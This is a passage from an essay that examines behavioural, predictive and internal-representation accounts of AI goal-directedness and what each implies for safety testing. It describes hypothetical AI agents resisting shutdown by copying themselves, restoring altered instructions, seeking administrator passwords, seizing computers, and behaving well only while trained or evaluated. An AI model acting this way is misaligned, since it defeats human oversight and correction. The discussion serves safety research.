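This example applies the definition to a ball in a bowl, a thermostat, and a chess engine, using invented numbers. Suppose testers try ten kinds of disturbance in each system's usual setting, such as nudging the ball, opening a window, or removing one of the chess engine's pawns. They then try ten that damage or shut down the system itself, such as cracking the bowl, cutting the thermostat's wire, or closing the chess program.

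| System | Target | Target as a share of the basin | Ordinary disturbances overcome | Attacks on the system overcome | Means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | Rest at the bottom | 1 in 100 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Rolling downhill |
| Thermostat and heater | Room within half a degree of 20 °C | 1 in 30 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Heater on or off |
| Chess engine | Checkmate | 1 in 9,000 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Thousands of different sequences of moves |

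The ball rolls back after a nudge, but a coin on the side of the bowl stops it. The thermostat keeps the room warm despite a draught or a cold night, but not when the fuel tank is empty. The chess engine can still win after an unfamiliar opening and the loss of a pawn, by a route nobody planned. Ranking the three by how many ordinary disturbances they overcome gives the order most people would expect, but ranking them by the ratio of target to basin puts the ball above the thermostat. That ratio would also change if someone drew the edge of the target differently.

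### The ball in the bowl

Many philosophers think the table should not include the ball. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau points out that a marble in a bowl and a swinging pendulum both show persistence and flexibility, yet nobody thinks they have goals. Nagel saw that if every process that settles into equilibrium counted as goal-directed, the term would apply to nearly everything and would be useless.

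Nagel therefore added a requirement that the forces disturbing a system and the forces restoring it be independent, except where the system itself links them. In a steam engine with a governor, the engine's speed and the spread of the governor's arms affect each other only because an engineer connected the two. Without that connection, any speed could occur with any spread. Nagel thought that in the bowl, the laws of nature alone balance the forces. Bedau replies that the bowl's structure matters too, because if you shatter the bowl, the marble no longer returns to the middle.

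Requiring greater complexity does not fix Nagel's account either. Bedau imagines a pendulum with a steel bob on a rubber band, hanging from a balloon above an electromagnet. The length of the rubber band depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. This pendulum is very complicated, but it has no more of a goal than a simple one.

Bedau thinks value is at least part of what equilibrium systems lack. If an animal had an organ like a marble in a bowl that helped it balance, the marble would belong to a goal-directed system because the animal would benefit, even though the physics would be the same. This may be a good account of how people ordinarily talk about purposes, but it is a poor safety criterion because it can exclude dangerous machines. A machine that continued to cover farmland with solar panels after everyone had died is the kind of machine people fear, yet it might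 benefit nobody, so on Bedau's account it would lack part of what a genuine goal needs.

Flint accepts that the ball is a weak optimizing system. A barrier across the slope would stop a ball moved only by gravity, but a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom of the valley could lift it over. Systems range from the ball alone to the ball with a very capable robot, with each overcoming more obstacles than the last. This answers Nagel's worry reasonably well, because the ball gets a low score instead of a misleading "yes", and the term "optimizing system" still excludes billiard balls and satellites.

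Bedau also objects that if every equilibrium system counts as goal-directed, a broken device would count as directed towards the wrong goal. For safety, this is a strength of the view. A thermostat wired backwards pushes a warm room towards an unbearable temperature, and the people in the room should care more about that than about the temperature its designer intended.

### Goals that are missed or do not exist

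Okasha points out that a process can have a goal it never reaches. A salmon may swim hundreds of miles towards the stream where it hatched and find that the stream has dried up. The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised a harder case in 1959. People have searched for the Holy Grail and the philosopher's stone, so an object that does not exist can direct behaviour, even though it cannot send signals to correct the searcher's course.

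Treating goal-directedness as a matter of degree helps with the salmon but not with the alchemist. Lee and McShea's measure of persistence counts moves towards a goal, so a fish that heads steadily for the place where the stream used to be scores well even though it fails. But the measures require the researcher to know where the goal is, and the philosopher's stone has no location, so nobody can count the alchemist's moves towards it.

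A defender can appeal to hypothetical behaviour and say that the alchemist would stop searching if the stone turned up. Okasha allows that this may help but thinks it is better to look inside the system. The alchemist might also stop for a large enough pile of gold, and then it is unclear whether the goal was the stone or the money. More generally, Okasha argues that what a system actually does is compatible with many accounts of its goal. A more precise score for persistence would not settle which account is right.

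The objection does less damage to a theory of danger than to a theory of purpose. Suppose someone tells an AI agent to prove a false conjecture, and the agent takes over more and more computers to continue its search. It can never find a proof, but it reliably gains control of more computers, and that is the outcome that harms people. A behavioural account can describe this outcome, but it would be hard to use the account to predict the takeover from the assigned goal alone.

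### Systems that nobody has disturbed

If nothing ever gets in a system's way, its behaviour doesn't show whether it would persist. A guided torpedo in calm water with a stationary target may travel in the same straight line as an unguided one. The usual reply is that persistence is a disposition, like the fragility of a glass that nobody has dropped. Flint's definition covers what would happen from any state in the basin, so a system that is never disturbed can still satisfy it.

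This reply saves the definition but leaves the practical problem unsolved. A scale with many degrees doesn't help, because there is no evidence for placing a system on it. Getting that evidence requires disturbing the system, and the choice of disturbance matters. Okasha describes *Portia* spiders, which take detours around obstacles to reach prey they can no longer see, and appear to study the ground first. Experiments showed that they follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of vision. Someone who had only watched the detours would have expected the spiders to cope with far more than they can.

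With AI agents, people could make the opposite mistake. If an agent has finished a thousand tasks and nobody told it to stop during any of them, its record is almost no evidence of how it would respond to being told to stop. Safety engineers most want to know how a very capable system would respond to people trying to regain control of it, but they cannot safely test this at full scale.

### From criteria to rating scales

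Researchers have begun to turn behavioural criteria into scores for AI systems. Lassiter and Bent, for example, survey ways of testing "agenticness" on five dimensions, which include goal-directed behaviour and autonomy. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, go further and propose a scale for deciding how closely people should supervise a system. Their Functional Intentionality Test gives it 0 to 4 points on each of five dimensions:

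- purpose, or behaviour organised around a stable objective
- foresight, or anticipation of later consequences
- volition, or action the system starts itself beyond following prompts
- temporal commitment, or persistence over time and through disturbances
- coherence, or consistency between means and ends

The average falls into one of five levels. Level 0 is below 1, level 1 runs from 1 up to 2, level 2 from 2 up to 3, level 3 from 3 up to 3.6, and level 4 is anything higher. Chiappetta and Mahari estimate that an imagined assistant that drafts and revises contracts with little oversight would score about 3.0, which is level 3. They would have a lawyer approve its key clauses, and they would limit the changes it could make alone.

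Chiappetta and Mahari took their dimensions from philosophy and from the way courts infer intent. Nobody can observe an intention, so a prosecutor may point out that the accused bought poison, insured the victim's life, and hid the bottle. Each step makes more sense as part of a plan. A court treats such conduct as a sign of the accused's state of mind. Chiappetta and Mahari use similar evidence to support a narrower claim, because they define functional intentionality as the pattern of behaviour itself and say explicitly that it is not consciousness or legal personhood.

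Their practical concern is that no one may be held responsible when an AI agent causes harm through a long chain of unforeseen steps. The developer may lack the state of mind the law requires, the user may be too far removed from the decision, and the system cannot bear legal duties. A high score would be a reason to set up stronger oversight before anything went wrong, but it would not make the machine guilty.

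Chiappetta and Mahari have proposed the test but not validated it, and they acknowledge that a system might behave differently under evaluation and that human raters may disagree. If the contract assistant scored 3 on every dimension, one rater taking one point off one dimension would be enough to lower its average to 2.8 and drop it a level.

Averaging also hides differences that matter to how dangerous an agent is. An agent with full marks on every dimension except foresight, where it scored zero, would average 3.2 and reach the same level as one with moderately high marks on every dimension. Chiappetta and Mahari partly address this by recommending safeguards for particular dimensions. But the score for temporal commitment rises when a system maintains its plan through interruptions, and the scale does not distinguish an agent that continues after a network failure from one that continues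 after its user says no.

### Which obstacles a dangerous system overcomes

How well the behavioural view works as a safety criterion depends on that distinction. The view can be applied without settling whether a system is conscious. It predicts behaviour under new disturbances only to the extent that they resemble the tested ones, and Lee and McShea stress that their scores belong to a particular environment. Its biggest weakness is that it does not separate dangerous systems from harmless ones well. For example, a chess engine is far more persistent and flexible than a thermostat but no more dangerous.

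Persistence matters when other things are equal. Imagine two AI agents with the same skills and the same access to a company's servers, each trying to speed up its website. Both find that they lack permission to change a file. One reports the problem and stops, while the other searches for an administrator's password. The agent that searches is more dangerous. Now add a third agent that works for hours through crashed servers and missing software but stops as soon as a person refuses permission. It may overcome more obstacles than the agent that searches for a password, but it is safer, so ranking the two by the number of obstacles they overcome would put them in the wrong order.

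The view therefore needs two additions, one of which is breadth. The chess engine overcomes obstacles only on a board, whereas a threatening system would have to overcome many kinds of obstacles, including ones it had never encountered. The reviewer of Flint's essay makes a related point by defining agency as optimization plus learning, meaning that an agent can steer a whole class of environments without knowing beforehand which one it is in. The reviewer argues that without some such addition, the risk from AI falls into the same category as pandemics and runaway global warming, which need very different solutions.

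The other addition is a separate score for human correction. Flint's essay helps to show what to look for. A robot that moves a vase can cope if you move the vase back, but a small fault in its code can disable it, and a change to a few memory cells can give it a new destination. These weaknesses let people stop or redirect it. A tree has fewer such weaknesses. It can regrow from a stump, and to change the shape of its leaves you would have to alter the genes in all its cells at once. An AI agent would become more like the tree if it ran copies of itself on other machines, or restored its old instructions after someone had changed them.

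A system that resists correction also needs breadth and capability to be dangerous. A dandelion grows back after a gardener cuts it, but it lacks both and threatens nobody. A dangerous system does not have to persist for long. Okasha observes that people often pursue a goal briefly and then give up or turn to something else. A person can do terrible damage in that time. Long persistence matters most for harms that take many steps, which is why researchers also measure goal drift, in which AI agents gradually depart from their assigned goals.

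Testers can measure an agent's response to correction fairly directly by refusing it a permission, interrupting it halfway through a task, or replacing its instructions, and recording how often it complies. But an agent that complies only because it recognises the test would get the same score as one that always complies.

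## The view that goals are whatever best predicts behaviour

Okasha objected to the behavioural view because a system's behaviour fits many accounts of its goal, and concluded that it is better to look inside the system. Decades earlier, the philosopher Daniel Dennett had instead argued that a system has a goal if assuming the goal reliably predicts what the system will do. In his view, if two accounts of the goal predict equally well, there may be no fact about which is right. Several AI researchers have adopted this idea because they can measure how accurate predictions are.

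### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. Someone who takes the physical stance works from the laws of physics and the state of the thing's parts. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that it will work as its makers intended, as most of us do when we set an alarm clock. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants. For example, a person playing against a chess computer can assume that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and so predict that it will take an undefended queen, even though they can't calculate the currents in its chips.

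In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett described two opposing views of belief. Realists think having a particular belief is like having a virus, an objective fact about what is inside a person. Interpretationists think it is more like having style or talent. Dennett drew on both views, holding that beliefs are objective but that only someone who uses the predictive strategy can detect them.

The strategy does not require the system to feel anything. The mathematician Timothy Gowers uses "want" in much the same way when he writes about the risk from AI. Cheung, in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what 'AI wants' means* (2026), explains that Gowers means outward behaviour that makes sense as the pursuit of aims, not felt urges. People already talk this way when they say that a cat scratching at the door "wants in".

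Dennett was willing to take the intentional stance even towards a thermostat. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposed a stricter condition. The same mechanical explanation applies whenever a thermostat switches the heating on, so saying that it wants something adds nothing. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers all of those cases and only those. Assuming that the animal wants food does cover them, and it allows predictions that nobody could otherwise make.

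### The triviality problem

Economists and AI theorists often represent a goal as a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. One argument for AI risk starts from the premise that a very capable agent would have consistent preferences, because inconsistent ones would lead it to waste resources. With consistent preferences, it would act as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. On this argument, it would therefore pursue its goal relentlessly, whatever people wanted.

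In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah pointed out a gap in this argument, which is that any behaviour maximises some utility function. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) gives the example of a creature that just twitches. If you assign a utility of 1 to the exact twitches it makes and 0 to everything else, the creature is a perfect maximiser. If it had twitched differently, another function would have fitted just as well. Saying that something maximises utility therefore predicts nothing until someone restricts which utility functions are allowed. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but says it misses an important connection between consistent preferences and pursuing goals. There may be such a connection, but it would have to come from more than the fact that a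 utility function fits.

In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah suggests that to say a system has a goal is to predict what it will do in circumstances it has not met before. He imagines two programs that play noughts and crosses perfectly. One searches ahead for the best move, while the other looks up each position in a giant table. They play identically until someone reverses the rules, so that whoever gets three in a row loses. The searching program still plays perfectly, but the program with the table loses to even a moderately competent player. The argument for AI risk also relies on a prediction about new circumstances, that a system will resist being switched off because it could not then reach its goal.

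Shah also points out that people may describe a system as pursuing a goal either because the description predicts its behaviour in new circumstances very accurately or because they know too little about the system to describe it better. OpenAI Five, a program that played a team video game, learned by playing against itself. Someone who knows this can predict that it will cope badly with tricks it never met in training, such as standing still to turn invisible, while someone who knows only that it "wants to win" would expect it to cope. If we say that an AI system has a goal only because we know so little about it, that description is a weak basis for predicting that it will resist being switched off.

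### Agents against devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a contest between two kinds of explanation. A device explanation lists how the system reacts to each input. An agent explanation names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action towards it. Orseau and colleagues start by treating the two as equally likely and then apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities in the light of evidence:

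$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{A}{A+D}$$

Here *A* is the average probability of the observed actions under the agent explanations, and *D* is their average probability under the device explanations.

They tested this by moving a triangle around a grid that contained walls and four coloured balloons. The device explanations could use only what was in front of the triangle and the direction of its last move. In the agent explanations, the triangle was heading for a balloon but made mistakes at some rate. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device explanation by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to a balloon, they favoured the agent explanation by more than 900 to one. They also favoured the agent explanation when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, because simple reactions would probably not have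 got it there at all. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was classed as a device, although an onlooker might have said that it wanted to avoid walls.

This answers the triviality problem by excluding unusual goals or giving them a low starting probability. Orseau and colleagues allowed only four goals in their experiment. In the general version of their method, the longer a goal takes to describe, the lower its starting probability. The goal of making one exact series of twitches takes about as long to describe as the twitches themselves, so it explains them no better than a list of reactions would. "It wants to win at Go" is a very short description of the network that chose moves for the Go-playing program AlphaGo, whereas a mechanical description would be mostly a huge list of numbers. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the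 room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

The method has a technical weakness if the device explanations include every possible computer program. Some of those programs will themselves pursue goals, so the device explanations can never do worse than the goal explanations by more than a fixed amount. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run. A more basic limitation is that the method only picks the better of two explanations. It gave a 92 percent probability that a randomly moving triangle was a device, although neither explanation predicted the triangle's moves well.

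### Measuring the fit to a goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a score on a continuous scale, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. A tester first picks the system's decisions and a candidate goal, written as a utility function *U*. The tester then works out how a system with that goal would behave at every level of competence, assuming that it is otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision, these noisy goal-pursuers choose option *d* in situation *s* with probability

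$$\pi_\beta(d\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta U(d,s)}}{\sum_{d'}e^{\beta U(d',s)}}$$

where *U*(*d*, *s*) is the expected utility of choosing *d*. If β is zero, the choice is random. As β grows, the best option becomes almost certain. The score is how much better the most accurate of these goal-pursuers predicts the system's actual behaviour, π, than chance does:

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log\pi_\beta(D\mid s)-\log\frac{1}{n_D}\right)\right]$$

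The sum runs over all the system's decisions, *n* is the number of options at each one, and 𝔼 is the average over what the system really does. (When there are many decisions, *U* also has to take later choices into account.)

Take a system that faces one choice between two buttons and picks the better one 90 percent of the time. The noisy goal-pursuer that predicts it best also picks the better button 90 percent of the time, while chance gives each button 50 percent. With logarithms to base 2, which give an answer in bits, the score is

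$$0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx0.76-0.23=0.53$$

A system that picks at random scores 0, and one that always picks the better button scores 1. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so their scores are on a different scale. In their example, a mouse that goes towards its cheese 80 percent of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69.

A system that always picks the worse button also scores 1 bit, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a system is unlikely to fail so consistently by accident, and that anyone who dislikes this result could make the score negative for such a system.

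When testers don't know the goal, they can try a whole class of utility functions and keep the highest score. The triviality problem returns if those functions may depend on the system's own actions, because every deterministic system, including the twitching creature, then gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore score a system only against things outside it, such as who ends up with the cheese. For the same reason, they say scoring a language model against the text it produces would not be very informative.

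One experiment used programs that moved perfectly through a windy grid with a cliff along one edge, and widened the goal area from one square in each direction to four. The score against the official goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because reaching a bigger target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. But the score against the best-fitting goal stayed between 32 and 36. The programs always headed for the nearest squares of the target, so a narrower goal explained their behaviour better than the official one. A tester who knew only the official goal would have underestimated how predictable these programs were.

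### Whether the system would have acted differently

A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water perfectly. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that Orseau and colleagues' method could mistake the rock for an agent, because the method is based only on what a system actually does. They define an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. A firm would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive, but the rock would not adjust to a wider pipe.

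Their main example is a mouse on ice with a square on either side of it. The mouse reaches the square it aims for 75 percent of the time and otherwise slips to the other one. The cheese is usually on the right, so the mouse goes right. If experimenters move the cheese to the left and let the mouse learn about the change, it goes left. If they make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side, it should aim away from the cheese. A mouse that changes its behaviour in both cases is an agent by this definition.

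The same kind of experiment can separate a system's ultimate goal from its means of reaching it. If the experimenters make the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets cheese, and the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. MEG does not always make this distinction. MacDermott and colleagues prove that when a system can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, it must score at least as high for the nearer outcome as for the distant one. Testers can therefore look for evidence tomorrow of a goal that concerns next week, but the score does not show which outcome is the ultimate goal.

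A thermostat fails Kenton and colleagues' test for agency because it would keep switching on the heater in a cold room even if someone had rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to most programs that learn by reward. After training, such a program no longer adapts to changes in what its actions do, but the training process would have produced a different program if those actions had had different effects. AI agents built on language models are harder to classify. If one of them reads during a task that a command now deletes files instead of copying them, it can stop using the command without being retrained.

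MacDermott, who worked on both papers, and his co-authors later criticised the earlier one. Its method requires a researcher to label some variables, such as the slipperiness of the ice, as "mechanisms", but the paper does not specify what makes a variable a mechanism. Two descriptions of the same mouse can therefore give different answers. MEG avoids this problem but, like Orseau and colleagues' method, depends on what the system does in situations where someone has observed it.

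### Can anyone measure goals objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure is objective. Some of their arguments use odd cases, such as a mouse searching a grid that contains no cheese. No route is better than any other, so a determined search gets the same score as aimless wandering. Measures of persistence had the same problem with the alchemist looking for the philosopher's stone. Testers can partly solve it by including some grids with cheese.

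Rajcic and Søgaard's argument about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it may want to eat now or claim the cheese for later. These are all different goals, and each can be divided further. Researchers could define goals precisely for a mouse in a grid, but Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that such definitions would work outside toy examples.

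They also object that the formal models usually assume a single agent in an environment where nothing else reasons about it. Suppose two mice race for the same cheese, and one sees the other walk away from it. The mouse walking away may be bluffing, or just have a poor sense of smell. To interpret either mouse, an observer has to work out what it thinks the other will do. Methods exist for such cases, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious limitation now that developers run AI agents in large teams.

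Rajcic and Søgaard's most fundamental argument starts from Dennett's own account. If an interpretation is correct whenever it predicts well, several interpretations can be correct at once, each in its own context. Basing a measure on the intentional stance therefore means giving up the idea of a single right answer. They think the score describes how well a system fits a modelling framework, not a property of the system alone. They also doubt that looking for goals inside the system is the right approach, and would rather study how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations.

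Language models make these problems worse. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that people can usually guess what an animal wants, such as food or safety, and so can infer its beliefs from its behaviour. If a dog goes to the kitchen when nobody is there, it probably thinks there is food to steal. Nobody can be confident about what a language model wants or what it believes. Assuming it has human motives is risky. Cheung warns that someone might wrongly conclude that an AI agent wouldn't go to great lengths to pass a pointless test because no person would. Arghal and colleagues note that an observer can in principle identify an agent's goal from its behaviour by designing new environments for it, but only if the agent pursues the goal optimally, its behaviour carries over perfectly to new environments, and the observer can see everything relevant.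 They think these conditions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

The best reply is that a measure can be relative and still support reliable predictions. A car's speed depends on what you measure it against, but everyone who measures it against the road gets the same number, which is a good guide to the car's stopping distance. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes a similar point about MEG, which is explicitly relative to a stated set of candidate goals. Dennett also answered the worry that goals exist only in the observer's mind. He imagined a Martian who can calculate the path of every particle on Earth, and an Earthling who overhears a phone call and predicts that a man will soon drive home with a bottle of wine. The man might take any of several routes, but he arrives with the wine, and the Martian can't see how the Earthling knew. In a passage quoted in Lancaster University's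 *The intentional stance*, Dennett says there are patterns in human affairs that hold despite such physical variations. The Martian misses these patterns, which we describe in terms of beliefs and desires.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that scores from these measures may be useful in practice if researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about what someone can conclude from a score. "The mouse wants cheddar" and "the mouse wants cheese" lead to the same prediction in a room where the only food is cheddar, so it doesn't matter there which is right. Telling them apart requires a test with another cheese, such as brie. Similarly, the difference between "finish the task" and "finish the task unless someone says stop" matters a great deal when someone tells an AI agent to stop, but until then both goals predict the same behaviour.

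### Fit to a goal and danger

This view can be applied without settling whether a system is conscious, because a tester can calculate any of these scores from behaviour and some knowledge of the environment. For complicated systems, though, the calculation may be too large to carry out.

It does much worse at separating dangerous systems from harmless ones. The goal of not losing predicts a perfect noughts-and-crosses player's moves very well, but the player threatens no one. If it moves first, it has nine options, then seven, five and three, so its MEG score could in principle reach almost 10 bits, though the real figure is lower because several moves are often equally good. A system that makes only one decision, whether to shut down a city's power grid, can't score more than 1 bit, even if it always shuts the grid down when doing so serves its goal. The score depends partly on the number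 of decisions and the number of options in each, but not on how much harm those options would do.

Kenton and colleagues' definition has a similar problem. If someone reversed the effect of a heat-seeking missile's fins, a simple guidance system would steer it the wrong way, so the missile on its own would not count as an agent. Yet it is still dangerous to a pilot when its fins work normally. Shah's table of moves works as well as the searching program while the rules stay the same, and a table of attacks on computer networks could do real damage before anyone changed the networks.

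The scores are more useful when testers measure a goal they are worried about. They could compare how well "keep running after the user says stop" predicts the behaviour of two equally skilled AI agents. A high score for that goal would be alarming, while a high score for "do what the user says, including stopping" would be reassuring. However, MEG may be misleadingly low for a system whose goal nobody has thought to measure. A similar problem arises with a recommendation system that Kenton and colleagues examine, which designers had proposed as a way to avoid manipulating people. It would choose content by predicting clicks from a model of each user's original opinions. But if the model had learned from users' past clicks, a change in how content shifts opinions would also change what the system recommends. They conclude that the system could still be influencing opinions in a goal-directed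 way. Testers can find this effect only if they think to ask about opinions.

The intentional stance is meant to predict behaviour in new situations, so failure there would be especially damaging. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG scores behaviour only in the situations the system meets. Two almost identical systems can get very different scores if a different first move takes them to different parts of their environment. For the agent that had learned to collect a coin in a fixed place, the hypotheses that it pursued the coin and that it pursued the place would have scored equally well throughout training. Kenton and colleagues' method could have distinguished them, but only by moving the coin, which is easy in a simulated game and much harder when the new situation is a real chance to escape human control. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that if researchers could work out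 the algorithm a network had learned, they might be able to identify what it pursues even when its situation changes.

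## The view that a goal must be represented inside the system

A researcher who had found the mechanism that made the coin agent head for the usual spot could have predicted what it would do when the coin moved. This is the main reason for looking inside a system to find out what its goal is. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* contrasts the behavioural approach with a "mechanistic" one, which studies how an agent represents and uses a goal.

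More observation doesn't remove the difficulty. Arghal and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Bellot, Richens and Everitt that there are strict limits on what an observer can infer about an agent's goals when the agent's picture of the world differs from the real one, or when conditions change. For example, an AI agent that deletes a company's backup files may be trying to free up storage no matter what is lost, or it may wrongly believe that the files are duplicates. The deletion looks the same in both cases, but telling the agent that these are the only copies would stop it only if it had believed they were duplicates.

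### Representation is not experience

A representation of a goal is an internal state that carries information about an outcome and helps to select actions that lead to it. A car's navigation system has one, because it stores the destination address, uses it to compare routes, and finds a new route there if the driver misses a turn. Nobody supposes that arriving matters to the system, so it can represent a goal without having any inner experience. It is also harmless, so representing a goal is not enough to make a machine dangerous. At most, this view can help us better predict which outcomes a capable machine will steer toward.

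In *A Tale of Two Animats*, Albantakis (2017) compares two types of simple artificial organisms that evolved in a computer simulation, each controlled by a small neural network. In one type, signals passed through the network in one direction only, while the other type's network contained elements that influenced one another. Both types were equally fit, but Albantakis argues that only the second forms an autonomous entity, and that whether goals mean anything to a system depends on what it is rather than what it does. The difference in wiring may matter for whether a system has an inner life, but it would matter to a safety engineer only if it made the two types behave differently in new situations.

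### The lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) imagines a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour without any intelligence. A person can type only so many sentences in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite, though enormous. Programmers list every conversation in which one side's replies are sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types the next line. After each new sentence from the person, it repeats the search using everything typed so far. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

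*Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, reveals its lack of intelligence. Block had considered one possible sign, that the machine could not discuss the latest news. He answered that an intelligent castaway couldn't either, and that the programmers could keep updating the list.

A system that looks up its actions in a table can be as dangerous as one that plans. Suppose two AI agents run a company's computer network. The first works out what to do from a stored target. The second looks up its actions in a table, which programmers filled by recording what the first agent would do in each situation. If the first agent would copy itself to another machine when someone tried to shut it down, the table contains that action too. The two agents are equally dangerous as long as the table covers every situation that arises.

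No real table could cover every sequence of events. With twenty possible events at each step, ten steps allow about ten trillion sequences, and each further step multiplies that by twenty. If engineers install a new kind of security barrier, the table has no entry for it, so the agent that uses the table stops or does something irrelevant, while the planner can look for a way round the barrier. Shah's two noughts-and-crosses programs differed in the same way once someone reversed the rules.

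The planner is therefore more dangerous in situations its builders did not foresee. It is also harder to inspect. Programmers had to put each harmful action into the table, so an inspector with enough time could find it there. The planner may contain only a target and a way of working out how to reach it, with no list of harmful actions to find.

### Shimi and Ngo on where goal-directedness lies

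The AI safety researcher Adam Shimi accepts that internal structure is useful evidence but denies that it defines goal-directedness. He argues that researchers want to know whether a system is goal-directed so that they can predict how safe and useful it will be, and that both depend only on what it does. In his view, two systems that would act alike in every possible situation are equally goal-directed, even if one is a giant lookup table. Nobody can observe a system in every situation, so researchers have to work out its behaviour from its code or network.

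Richard Ngo, who also works on AI safety, compared goal-directedness to anger. Knowing that people are angry helps us judge whether they are safe to be near, but anger is an internal state. People can pretend to be angry, and two equally angry people may behave differently if one is too tired to fight. Shimi replied that if you would act the same in every situation whether you were angry or pretending, the difference would not matter to someone who only wants to know whether you will punch them.

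Ngo thought this case too remote from reality to guide our concepts, because two generally intelligent systems could hardly always act alike without thinking alike, unless one of them was an infinite lookup table. He preferred the example of AlphaGo. The full program searches through many possible games, but one of its networks can play very well without searching. It would be hard to tell the two apart by watching them play, but knowing which one you face helps you predict its moves in new positions.

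Shimi later conceded that his argument from prediction probably failed, though he still held that identical behaviour means identical goal-directedness. By then the two disagreed mainly about a definition. Shimi's "behaviour" includes everything a system would do in situations it has never met. The best evidence of what it would do is often inside the system, so a safety engineer who followed either view would look there.

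Ngo has also proposed six abilities that make a system more of an agent, each of which comes in degrees:

- self-awareness, or understanding that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world
- planning, or considering many possible courses of action, including long ones
- consequentialism, or choosing between plans by the value of their outcomes
- scale, or taking account of effects that are far away or far in the future
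- coherence, or working as a unit towards the plan it judges best
- flexibility, or changing its plans as circumstances change

Self-awareness here is a kind of knowledge and doesn't require experience. A calculator has none of the six abilities, and a navigation system is slightly consequentialist because it routes drivers around traffic. Ngo thought these abilities would not come with intelligence alone and that training would have to select for them. Developers now train AI agents on long tasks, which probably rewards planning and flexibility. Ngo also stressed that the content of a goal matters, because a system with all six abilities might never seek influence if its goal were to stay subordinate to people.

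### Learned optimisers and misgeneralised goals

In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave a reason, specific to machine learning, to look inside a system. Training searches for a network that scores well on an objective the designers chose. It may find a network that itself searches, comparing possible plans and choosing the one that does best on an objective represented inside the network. Hubinger and colleagues called such a network a mesa-optimiser, or learned optimiser. Its objective can differ from the designers' objective, and if both lead to the same actions during training, the difference will not show up in the training scores.

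A related failure is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. The coin agent still made its way skilfully through the game after researchers moved the coin. If it had lost its skills too, it would have got stuck at the first obstacle. A dangerous agent that lost its skills would likewise be much easier to stop than one that kept them.

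Hubinger and colleagues were most worried about a learned optimiser that understands its training. It might behave well to keep training from changing its objective, then stop behaving well once it no longer expected such changes. Passing more tests would then be weak evidence that the system is safe, because a system with this strategy would pass them too.

Ngo found their definition promising but doubted the idea of an "explicitly represented" objective, because it is hard to say what is explicitly represented even in a human brain. Goal misgeneralisation does not depend on that idea. The coin agent may have learned only to keep moving towards the usual spot, without comparing plans. So a search for learned optimisers would miss some misgeneralised goals.

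Researchers have since found planning inside several networks. Arghal and colleagues describe a language model that learned to predict moves in Othello and formed an internal representation of the board, which influenced its predictions. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that a language model writing rhyming verse often chose the rhyming word before it began the line. Other researchers found plans in networks that had learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, although nobody had built a planning procedure into them. These findings make learned optimisers more plausible, but planning a rhyme is far from having a lasting objective that conflicts with the designers'.

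### Looking for a goal inside a language model agent

Arghal and colleagues also looked inside the language model that navigated their grids. They used GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model that OpenAI released in 2025. It received the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares on each side and ranged from open floors to mazes. For each combination of size and wall density, the researchers made ten random grids and ran the model ten times on each.

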